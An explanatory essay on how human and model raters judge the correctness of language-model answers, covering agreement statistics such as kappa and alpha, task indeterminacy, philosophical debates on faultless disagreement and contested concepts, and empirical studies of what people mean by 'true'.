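# How people judge whether a language model's answer is correct

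## Who judges a model's answer, and how agreement is measured

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a question or instruction. Claims about how often it is right ultimately depend on a person judging whether its answers are correct, and people who check the same answer with the same care often disagree, even when the question is easy. In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested question-answering systems, forerunners of today's chatbots, and one of its questions was who Tom Cruise was married to. The answer in the news archive used for the test was Nicole Kidman. The NIST assessors all understood this, but they disagreed about how much an answer should include. Some accepted "Kidman" alone, while others marked it as inexact. Some accepted "actress Nicole Kidman", while others thought that was too much.

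Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), counted how often assessors disagreed about the same response. Three assessors independently gave each of 15,948 responses one of four labels: right, wrong, inexact, or unsupported by the document the system cited. They disagreed on 11.8% of the responses, but most responses were plainly wrong, which makes agreement easy. Among the 3,725 responses that at least one assessor labeled something other than wrong, they disagreed on half. About a third of all disagreements were between "right" and "inexact".

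### Where human verdicts enter

A rater is anyone who judges an answer, whether a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. Raters start work before any model replies, because someone has to write the answer key for a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to compare models. For each question, the key gives a reference label (also called a gold label), which is the answer or verdict that the benchmark's authors treat as right. Such a label records what particular people found or decided. For example, NIST's key had no answer for 46 of its 500 questions because neither the assessors nor any competing system had found one in about a million news articles. A system earned credit on those questions by replying that no answer existed.

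When several raters label the same item, researchers usually choose one label by majority vote, which can be more accurate than a single rater's label. If three raters each have an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), assuming that a right answer exists and that the raters' mistakes are independent. If most raters share a misconception, the majority label will be wrong however many raters there are. Majority voting also discards the margin, so a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. NIST instead used adjudication, in which a further decision resolved the assessors' differences.

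Models mostly answer in free text, so someone must decide whether a response matches the reference answer. The rules for this vary widely, and a percentage correct means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) has the rater mark a response correct if it contains at least one of the reference answers. The rater need not check the rest unless it is irrational enough to invalidate the whole response. Under that rule, "actress Nicole Kidman" passes, and so does a reply that names Kidman but gets the year of the wedding wrong. NIST's guidelines, by contrast, told assessors to mark a correct answer as inexact if it included extra text, even a sound justification. That strict rule makes sense for NIST's purpose, which was to test whether a system could isolate the exact answer.

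For longer answers, the rater often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 615 questions from business-school teaching cases, 339 of them classed as subjective. Software turned each instructor's written solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria, and a language model, called a model judge, graded every response against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average of 88.4% with partial credit but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Both figures come from the same answers, rubrics and judge, and they differ only because of a human decision about whether a mostly complete answer counts as correct. To check the automatic grading, three trained raters wrote their own rubrics for a subset of questions and graded the responses before seeing the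 machine's versions.

Model judges are popular because human raters are slow and expensive, and on some tasks replacing them appears to do no harm. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the only human rater on 97% of 200 free-text answers, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 92%. The study had no independent reference label, so these figures measure agreement with that person rather than accuracy.

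Some rating tasks need no answer key. The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the task allows it. Developers also use such choices to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would pick. The predicted probability of preferring answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)), so an even split among raters pulls the two scores together. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. This procedure rewards perceived correctness (how correct an answer looks to a rater), which matches actual correctness only as far as raters can tell the difference.

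The user judges an answer last, when deciding whether to rely on it. Users usually do this alone, without a reference label or rubric, and often they asked the question because they did not know the answer.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose that two raters each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect, with these results:

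| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Raters A and B agree on 85 out of 100 answers, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. A accepts 88% of the answers and B accepts 87%. If each gave verdicts at random at those rates, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the answers and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, so they would agree about 78% of the time.

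Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. The raters agreed 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.31 counts as "fair", but *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes the various cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary.

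Kappa depends heavily on the mix of answers. If the same two raters jointly accept 43 answers, jointly reject 42 and split on 15 as before, raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.70. Kowalska and colleagues show this effect with two veterinary examiners who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data and kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

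The same thing happens when people rate models. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers of Persian labelled models' answers about idioms and proverbs. They agreed on 94% of the answers from Qwen3-235B, with a kappa of 0.58, and on 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.84. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 86% for Qwen and 47% for GPT-4.1. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports the extreme case, with a kappa of exactly 0.000 on some subsets because one rater picked the dominant label every time. If rater A accepts everything, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal rater B's acceptance rate, so the numerator of kappa is zero.

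Researchers who get a low kappa often blame lopsided data. *SpecEval* (2025), in which raters judged whether models' responses complied with a developer's written rules, attributes its low values to the fact that most responses complied. That explanation may well be right, but it is also convenient, and researchers can easily check it by computing agreement separately for each verdict. Agreement on a verdict is twice the number of answers to which both raters gave it, divided by that doubled number plus the number of answers on which they disagreed. In the table above, agreement on "correct" is 160/175, or 91%, and agreement on "incorrect" is 10/25, or 40%. These two raters therefore have trouble agreeing on which answers are wrong, which should worry anyone who uses their labels to count a model's errors.

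Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

The chance term in alpha is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole table, regardless of who gave them, would differ. The table holds 200 verdicts, 175 "correct" and 25 "incorrect", so this probability is 2 × 175 × 25 / (200 × 199) = 0.220. The raters actually differed on 0.15 of the answers, which makes alpha 1 − 0.15/0.220, or about 0.32. Alpha is only roughly equivalent to kappa when two raters both label every item, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, calls them equivalent. The two figures are close here because the raters accept answers at nearly the same rate, and they differ more when one rater is much more lenient than the other. Alpha is useful in practice because it works with any number of raters, allows missing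 labels, and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Content analysts commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

Raters often disagree when they compare two answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The study dropped one rater for agreeing too little with the others, and the remaining five still reached an alpha of only 0.47. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. Raters agree more when they mark answers against a reference. Two raters using the rule from *A Tale of Two Error Categories* reached a kappa of 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on questions chosen for their ambiguity. Both had helped write the paper,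 though, so they presumably understood the rule better than hired annotators would.

Model judges can disagree with each other too. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three model judges identical prompts and found an average kappa of 0.118 between them. In one category, their raw agreement was high only because all three answered "false" almost every time. They did not agree on which answers were the exceptions.

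### Agreement and the existence of a right answer

All these statistics measure reliability, which is how consistently raters apply labels. James stresses that this differs from validity, which is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to. Two raters who believe the same myth will agree perfectly and both be wrong. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI systems, makes the same point about model judges. Some of them favour whichever answer comes first, and two judges with that bias can agree very well. Comparing their verdicts will not reveal the bias, but showing each judge the same pair in the opposite order will, because a biased judge will then choose a different answer.

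Low agreement is equally poor evidence that no right answer exists. The two raters in the table split on 15 answers. Those could be sums that one rater checked carelessly, in which case each has a correct verdict. They could all be like the Kidman example, where the facts are settled but the instructions are not. Or they could be replies to moral questions on which informed people differ. Kappa would be 0.31 in all three cases. That estimate is also imprecise, since with 100 answers the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.58.

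Changing the task can separate these cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students classify political texts for 14 concepts. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The texts were not model answers, but the job was much the same. For one concept with low agreement, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and added guidance for mixed cases, and the same students then relabelled the same texts. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, so much of the original disagreement had come from the instructions. The rest might be carelessness or real ambiguity. An arbitrary rule that settled every hard case would raise alpha further without making the labels more accurate.

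Some disagreement between raters comes from how they are allowed to respond. Most studies use forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts this with response sets, in which raters select every option they find reasonable. If two raters both think that "yes" and "no" are defensible, one may pick "yes" and the other "no" under forced choice, which counts as disagreement even though they hold the same view of the answer.

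## Questions with one right answer, several, or none

Whether "yes" and "no" can both be defensible depends on the question. The table separates five kinds of question and gives a test for each.

| Kind of question | Definition | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | One answer is right, and a method that everyone accepts will find it | Would redoing the sum or looking it up show who slipped? |
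| Ambiguous question | The wording has several reasonable readings, with different right answers | Does the disagreement vanish once the question spells out one reading? |
| Vague term | The term has one meaning but no sharp boundary | Do people agree about the clear cases and differ only near the boundary? |
| Open factual question | One answer is right, but people or evidence conflict about which | What evidence would settle it, if anyone could get it? |
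| Taste or value | The answer depends at least partly on what someone likes or thinks good | Could two people share every fact and the same reading, and still disagree? |

A contested question is one to which informed people give conflicting answers. It may be an unsettled factual question or a question of value, so knowing that a question is contested isn't enough to know whether anyone is right.

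Questions about settled facts are the simplest case. In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), the philosopher Crispin Wright describes two diners who agree to leave a 12% tip but disagree about how much that is. At least one of them is wrong, whether because of a mistake in mental arithmetic, a wrong key pressed on a phone, or a faulty phone.

People often ask ambiguous questions without noticing. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November, so "When did it come out?" has two right answers. A grader whose answer key has only one of those dates will mark the other wrong. In 2020 Sewon Min and colleagues built AmbigQA, an early test of how models handle such questions, from a standard collection of questions that people had typed into Google. They found that more than half of the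 questions in that collection were ambiguous.

Vagueness is a different problem from ambiguity. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate this with "harmful" and "tall". "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, so the reader has to choose a meaning. "Tall" has a single meaning but is vague, because there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. For example, a rater who takes "harmful" to mean emotional harm must still decide how upset someone has to be to count as harmed.

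Open factual questions have a right answer that nobody can yet demonstrate. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) imagines two research groups that study the same epidemic without knowing of each other. One concludes that it probably spread to humans from birds, and the other that it probably came from spores in the soil. Even if both groups reasoned well from the evidence they had, the epidemic had an actual source, and better evidence could reveal it.

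A question is subjective, as the term is used here, if no single answer to it is objectively right. Disagreement alone does not show that a question is subjective, because one of the parties may be mistaken.

Variation in a model's own answers does not show that a question is ambiguous. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a model's uncertainty from the ambiguity of the problem. A model may give many different wrong answers to a clear question because the question is too hard for it. Still, unclear questions tend to get more wrong answers. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions. They sorted the questions into three risk categories by how many of the six answers were wrong. Questions that lacked specificity had about 2.4 times the odds of falling into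 a riskier category. Some of those errors may come from the scoring, since an answer that is right under one reading of the question can be marked wrong if the reference answer assumes another.

### Scoring a model when several responses are valid

In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when a benchmark has ambiguous or vague items but only one reference label for each. They use the term "task indeterminacy" when some items have more than one correct response. Their example asks whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may take the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The question doesn't specify which reading to use.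 If ten American raters all answered no, their agreement would only reflect where they grew up.

Guerdan and colleagues define an item's valid response set as all the responses that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instruction. For the Cheesehead question, the set is {yes, no}. They then compare two scores:

usual score = P(model's response = reference label)

true performance = P(model's response is in the valid response set)

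If the reference label is valid, every response that matches it is also valid, so the usual score can never be too high. In an experiment with randomly generated data, the usual score understated true performance, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items. But if the raters' majority label is wrong, the score can be too high, because a model can get credit for repeating the mistake.

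Suppose that a benchmark has 100 multiple-choice questions, 20 of them indeterminate. A model matches the reference label on 72 of the 80 determinate questions and 10 of the 20 indeterminate ones, so its usual score is 82%. Finding every valid response would take a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose two ways to bound true performance without doing so. For the prevalence bound, evaluators only estimate how many questions are indeterminate, for instance by checking a sample. They don't know which questions those are, so all 18 mismatches could be valid answers, and true performance lies between 82% and 100%. For the partition bound, evaluators identify the indeterminate questions. Only the 10 mismatches on those questions could be valid, which narrows the range to 82–92%.

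The narrower range is reliable only if the questions are sorted correctly. One method Guerdan and colleagues suggest is to treat questions with low agreement between raters as indeterminate. But raters may disagree about a hard sum because some of them got it wrong, and the model's wrong answers would then count as possibly valid. If only Americans rated a Cheesehead question, their agreement would make it look determinate when it isn't.

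Guerdan and colleagues reject the option of dropping every ambiguous item, because models need testing on judgements about safety and harm, which many people regard as inherently subjective. Evaluators could instead make the instructions more precise, for example by counting a comment as derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every item would then have exactly one right response, but a badly chosen list would still make the results misleading. The framework covers only forced-choice tasks, so it does not apply directly to the free-text answers that most users read.

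Under this definition of true performance, a model gets full credit for choosing one reading and never mentioning the others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. A bare yes or no for each book would not have shown the district how the model had interpreted the phrase. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful, but an unexplained "no" does little to help a Dutch user who asks about "Cheesehead", even though it is a valid response.

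### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

The idea of a valid response set, when applied to taste, assumes that two conflicting answers can both be right, which philosophers dispute. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2003) defines a faultless disagreement as a situation in which one person believes a proposition p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity believes that he is not, though both know the two artists' work well and have thought about it carefully. Kölbel thinks most people would accept that neither is wrong, at least about taste. Whether people think the same about moral claims is a separate empirical question.

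Two plausible principles seem to rule out faultless disagreement:

- It is true that p if and only if p.
- It is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Olivia believes p, and Felicity believes not-p.
2. Suppose that p. Then not-p is not true, so Felicity has made a mistake.
3. Suppose instead that not-p. Then p is not true, so Olivia has made a mistake.
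4. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The argument does not depend on the disagreement being about painting, so it applies to every disagreement. Its last step relies on classical logic, in which either p or not-p must hold. Intuitionistic logic does not assume this, but a variant of the argument still proves that it is not the case that neither party is mistaken.

#### The objectivist and contextualist replies

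Objectivists, whom Kölbel calls realists, accept the argument and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this leaves an obvious difference unexplained. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that somebody has miscounted, but when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume that anyone is mistaken. MacFarlane adds that if deliciousness were an objective property, most people would have to be bad at detecting it. Yet people call foods delicious without the caution that color-blind people show about red and green.

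A milder form of objectivism holds that someone can be wrong without being at fault. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that one party may believe something false while both follow the norms for forming beliefs. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a related view about people who have all the relevant information and use the same standards. Kölbel finds this puzzling for matters of taste, because if Olivia has overlooked nothing and reasoned flawlessly, it is hard to see how she could have reached a false belief. The milder view is more convincing for open factual questions, where evidence can be misleading. One of the groups studying the epidemic is wrong about its source, but there may be nothing it should have done differently.

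Contextualists instead deny that there is a disagreement. On their view, someone who says "sardines are tasty" means roughly that sardines taste good to the speaker, so two people with different tastes can both be right. MacFarlane objects that these two people would then disagree no more than if one said "My name is John" and the other said "My name is not John". Kölbel objects that people sometimes reject an old judgement without denying an old preference. A woman who preferred Matisse on Monday might spend Tuesday looking at paintings and decide on Wednesday that her belief in his superiority was false, though it would still be true that she had preferred him on Monday.

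Some contextualists reply that the standard belongs to the whole conversation. The philosopher Keith DeRose developed this idea for claims about knowledge, comparing the shared standard to a single scoreboard, and MacFarlane considers applying it to taste. If "tasty" refers to a standard that the speakers share, one of them denies what the other asserts. If they have no common standard yet, they may be arguing over which one to adopt. MacFarlane grants that this works reasonably well within a conversation, but people also disagree across conversations. An adult who dislikes fish sticks disagrees with their ten-year-old self, who loved them, and the two research groups disagree before they have heard of each other.

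#### The relativist reply

Kölbel keeps the disagreement but revises the second principle, so that a belief is mistaken if it is untrue from the perspective of the person who holds it. Olivia and Felicity believe contradictory propositions, but each belief is true from the believer's own perspective, so step 2 no longer shows that Felicity is mistaken. Some questions still have the same answer for everyone. If one person correctly believes that a room has 25 chairs, nobody else can correctly deny it. Kölbel thinks people learn this rule when they learn to speak and think, and also learn that others may differ about whether chocolate ice cream is delicious.

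MacFarlane argues that relative truth is not enough to produce disagreement. Suppose one person accepts at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and another rejects it at 3 p.m. On a theory where the truth of "Joe is sitting" varies with time, they have taken opposite views of the same proposition. But they do not disagree, because Joe may have stood up in between. The same problem arises if the truth of Abe's claim that apples are delicious depends only on Abe's taste, and the truth of Ben's denial only on Ben's.

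MacFarlane proposes judging both claims by the taste of whoever is assessing them. Abe therefore finds his own claim accurate and Ben's denial inaccurate, and Ben finds the reverse. The two claims cannot both be accurate by any one person's taste, so the disagreement is real, even though each man can defend his claim by his own taste.

Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, challenges relativists to explain what practical difference relative truth makes. MacFarlane (2006) suggests that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it if challenged. The discomfort of arguing may push people towards shared tastes and senses of humor, which could be why they say "that joke was funny" rather than "that joke amused me".

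*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises the further problem that a faultless disagreement never gives either party a reason to change their mind. If that is right, we can also test whether a disagreement is faultless by asking whether learning that an equally careful person disagrees would be a reason to look again. It would be for the tip, but probably not for the ice cream.

#### Whether such cases exist

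Iacona, in *Faultless or Disagreement*, accepts the original argument and denies that faultless disagreements exist. Two wine connoisseurs taste a €100 Barolo and a €100 Barbaresco. Each calls a different one better, and they soon drop the subject. Iacona thinks they are only expressing preferences, so neither is at fault, but they do not really disagree. A friend then tells them that the Barolo is no better than his €0.99 boxed wine. This time they argue, because they think anyone with enough experience would prefer the Barolo. Iacona considers this a real disagreement, in which somebody is wrong. On Iacona's account, "better" has a subjective and an objective use, and a dispute seems to be a faultless disagreement only when it is unclear which use the speakers have in mind.

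The debate about taste remains open. Dreier (2009) argues in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* that the main alternatives to contextualism do not solve the problem of disagreement either. *Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (2015) reports two studies of when people see a disagreement over claims about what might be the case. The results did not fit MacFarlane's predictions, but they do not directly settle the debate because the studies were not about taste.

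People who collect ratings can use Iacona's distinction to improve many instructions without settling the theory. A rater who has to pick the better of two poems may report a personal preference or estimate what experienced readers would say, and the instructions can specify which. On a question of taste, even committed objectivists have little reason to treat the minority's labels as errors, since they may have no way of finding out which side is wrong.

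### Essentially contested concepts

Even after the possible readings of a question are spelled out, people may disagree about which one is proper. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compares two remarks about a picture. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, both know what painting in oils means, but if one person says it is a work of art, the other may dispute what should count as art.

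Democracy is one of Gallie's main examples. Some people think it consists mainly in the majority's power to choose and remove governments. Others put more weight on every citizen having an equal chance of political leadership, or on citizens taking a continuous part in political life. Pointing out that they use the word differently does not settle the disagreement, since each group maintains that its own use is the right one.

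Gallie sets out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria.
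6. All sides trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept.
7. It is at least plausible that competition between them helps to sustain or develop what was valuable in the original.

He adds the last two to exclude words that merely confuse two separate ideas. He also links the third condition to ambiguity and the fourth to vagueness, so an essentially contested concept is both ambiguous and vague, and also involves a dispute about value.

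Gallie holds that these disputes can be rational even though no argument will end them. He imagines a game like skittles with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each has its own supporters. After an outstanding display of fast bowling, a wavering supporter of another team may have good reason to switch. More committed supporters may stay with their team but still count the performance in the fast team's favor. Likewise, people can recognize the force of an argument that doesn't convert them.

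The seventh condition is the hardest to verify, and Gallie leaves open whether democracy meets it, because rivalry over the word might only inflame conflicts. But his account explains why the people who write a benchmark cannot settle whether a country is democratic by writing a clearer question. They can choose a definition and grade models against it, but the score will measure how well a model applies that definition. Someone who rejects the definition could fail every item without making a factual mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat fixing the meaning of such a word as an exercise of power. They argue that when a model does this, the power moves from publicly accountable people, such as judges and legislators, to the model's designers.

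### How models choose when no answer is right

Language models will usually pick an answer even when none is better than the others. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models, mostly small and cheap, choose between two numbers, two common first names or two fictional city names. In each domain they paired about 200 items so that each appeared in two pairs. They presented every pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of about 20,000 comparisons per model in each domain. They then tested which of 29 features of the items, such as length, spelling and popularity, predicted the models' choices.

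The models had strong preferences, and they often shared them. The table shows how often an item with each feature won.

| Winning item | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
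| Name that came first in the question | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

For comparison, Blumer and colleagues ranked the numbers at random three times and let the higher-ranked number win each pair. The larger number then won between 41% and 55% of the time. A panel of these five models would therefore often agree on the larger number, although neither number is the right answer. Agreement between models can come from shared habits as easily as from shared knowledge. The models differed more in how often they chose whichever name came first, as the last row of the table shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 82% of the time, while three of the other models did so about half the time.

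Small changes in the wording of the question also altered the choices. When asked which of two names it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet, which is a sensible reading of an ambiguous question. It is harder to explain why "Please identify your preferred option" produced unusual results in some tests, since it seems to mean the same as "Which do you prefer?"

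Wording also affected how consistent the choices were. In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking of the numbers that fitted as many of a model's choices as possible. Only 0.2% of the choices contradicted the best ranking they found when they asked which number the model would put first, compared with a third when they asked which it would "personally fancy". The high consistency on the first question meant only that the model was following a simple rule.

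These effects varied between models. Wording accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variance in win rates, and random variation accounted for most of the rest. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording was not statistically significant for numbers or names. Some results for single features are also hard to reconcile. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini chose multiples of 10 in only 37% of the relevant comparisons, but in a follow-up that matched the numbers on other features as closely as possible, being a multiple of 10 made a number much more likely to win. The general finding that models have systematic preferences is therefore better supported than the explanation of any particular preference.

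## What people mean when they call an answer correct

People who know the same facts may still disagree about whether an answer is correct, because they apply different standards. In *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*, Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023) gave people real scientific findings, each with an invented news report about it. One finding was that unsafe abortion accounts for between 4.7% and 13.2% of maternal deaths worldwide each year. According to the report, abortion "is killing mothers" and accounts for up to 13.2% of maternal deaths. That follows from the finding, since a death from unsafe abortion is a death from abortion. But the report leaves out the lower estimate and the word "unsafe", so a reader could conclude that abortion is just as dangerous in a good hospital.

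Suppose that a language model gave the same reply to a user who asked how dangerous abortion is. A rater could judge it by at least five standards:

| Standard | What the rater asks | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the facts | Is each statement accurate? | Correct |
| Fit with the evidence | Did the model have good grounds for the reply? | Correct if the model drew on the study, but not if it guessed the figure |
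| Honesty | Does the reply seem meant to inform rather than mislead? | Depends on the motive that the rater sees behind the omissions |
| Completeness | Does the reply include what the user needs to avoid a misunderstanding? | Incorrect, because it omits "unsafe" and the lower estimate |
| Usefulness | Does the reply help this user? | Helps someone who wants a worst-case estimate of deaths, but not someone considering an abortion in a hospital |

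An instruction to mark the reply "correct" or "incorrect" does not tell the rater which row to use.

### Whether the source meant to mislead

In the first of two studies by Handley-Miner and colleagues, 672 US Democrats and Republicans read six reports like the one about abortion, all of them technically true. For each report, they rated how much the news outlet was trying to mislead its audience. They also said whether they would call the report true or false, assuming that the original finding was correct. The more a participant suspected an outlet of misleading people, the less likely that participant was to call its report true (a correlation of −0.56). This held for both Democrats and Republicans. But the correlation doesn't show that suspicion led people to call reports false, because they may have become suspicious of an outlet when its report seemed false.

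The second study avoided this problem by telling participants what the source intended. Each of 509 people read 24 short stories in which someone reported a wrong number. In one, a journalist learned that 463 people had attended a politician's rally but reported 499 or 500. In some versions the journalist wanted to inform the public accurately, and in others to make the politician look popular. The odds that a participant would call the report true were about 13 times as high when the source meant to inform as when the source meant to deceive. A participant with a 50% chance of calling a well-meaning source's report true would therefore have about a 7% chance of calling a deceptive source's report true.

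Participants were also more likely to accept 500 than 499, although 499 is closer to the real figure. A round number looks like an estimate, whereas 499 looks like an incorrect exact count. This result is less certain than the one about deception, because rounding had no significant effect in three preliminary experiments.

Handley-Miner and colleagues suggest that people may use the word "false" partly to warn others about an unreliable source, but they did not test this. They expect intentions to matter only when a claim is neither exactly right nor wildly wrong. All the participants were American, and none of them judged a language model, so it is unclear how far raters attribute motives to one. If they do, developers who train models on their verdicts may teach the models the same idea of truth. That could help with the abortion reply, since a suspicious rater would reject it for an omission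 that a check of each statement would miss. But the same suspicion could make a rater reject a harmless approximation from a model whose developer they distrust.

### The facts or the speaker's evidence

A model whose training data ended before an election may name the previous president when asked who is president now. Its answer fits the evidence it had but not the facts. Philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of fit makes a statement true. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines the coherence theory as the view that a proposition is true if it coheres with some specified set of propositions, such as a person's beliefs.

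In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss asked about 300 people without philosophical training what all true things have in common, and their answers varied widely. Reuter and Brun (2022), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, point out that people can use a word competently without being able to define it, so they asked people to judge particular cases. In one story, Maria tells a friend that she has a certain Rolex in her safe. She bought it years ago and has no reason to think it is gone, but a burglar has stolen it. In another, Robert says that Jill is at a party. She told him she would go, but she has changed her plans. Each of the 91 participants read one story. Of those who read Maria's, 57% called her answer true, and of those who read Robert's, 60% called his true. Only eight participants were unsure.

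A second study reversed the situation by making the speakers right by luck. Robert forgets that Jill told him she wouldn't go to the party and says she is there, and she turns out to be. About 65% of participants called his answer true. Maria forgets that she owns the Rolex and says it is not in her safe. She is right because the burglar has taken it, but only 35% called her answer true. The stories differ too much to show how often people reject a lucky answer, but some evidently do. A rater with the same attitude might reject a model's correct answer if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

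Participants who called Maria's mistaken answer true may simply have meant that she was honest. Reuter and Brun tested this in a third study, in which 71% of one group called her answer true. A second group first said whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge, so they could credit her honesty separately. In that group, 51% then called her answer true, but the difference was only marginally significant. A third group judged whether her answer was "correct" instead of "true", and 45% said yes. Honesty may therefore explain some of the verdicts, but Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" is also ambiguous and can mean either that an answer fits the facts or that it fits the speaker's beliefs.

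People's answers depended heavily on the exact question. Ricciardi and Reuter (2025), in *Truth and perspective*, gave 435 people one of two stories about a reasonable mistake. In one, Tom told Maria he would be at a party, so she says he is there. Each participant answered one of six questions about whether the claim was true. The table shows the wording for Maria's story, with percentages for both stories combined.

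| Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

The researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about whether the claim matched the facts, so all 435 remaining participants knew that it did not. About 76% of those who answered yes said they had looked at the claim from the speaker's point of view, compared with 16% of those who answered no. But they reported this after giving their verdicts, so some may have been justifying an answer they had reached in another way.

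Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. "True" may have two meanings, or a single meaning that is always relative to someone's information. Participants may also have silently added "as far as she knew" out of charity, or confused "true" with "truthful". The experiment does not show which is right. But anyone who wants raters to check facts can avoid most of the problem by asking about the claim itself ("Is it true that Tom is at the party?") rather than about the model's answer.

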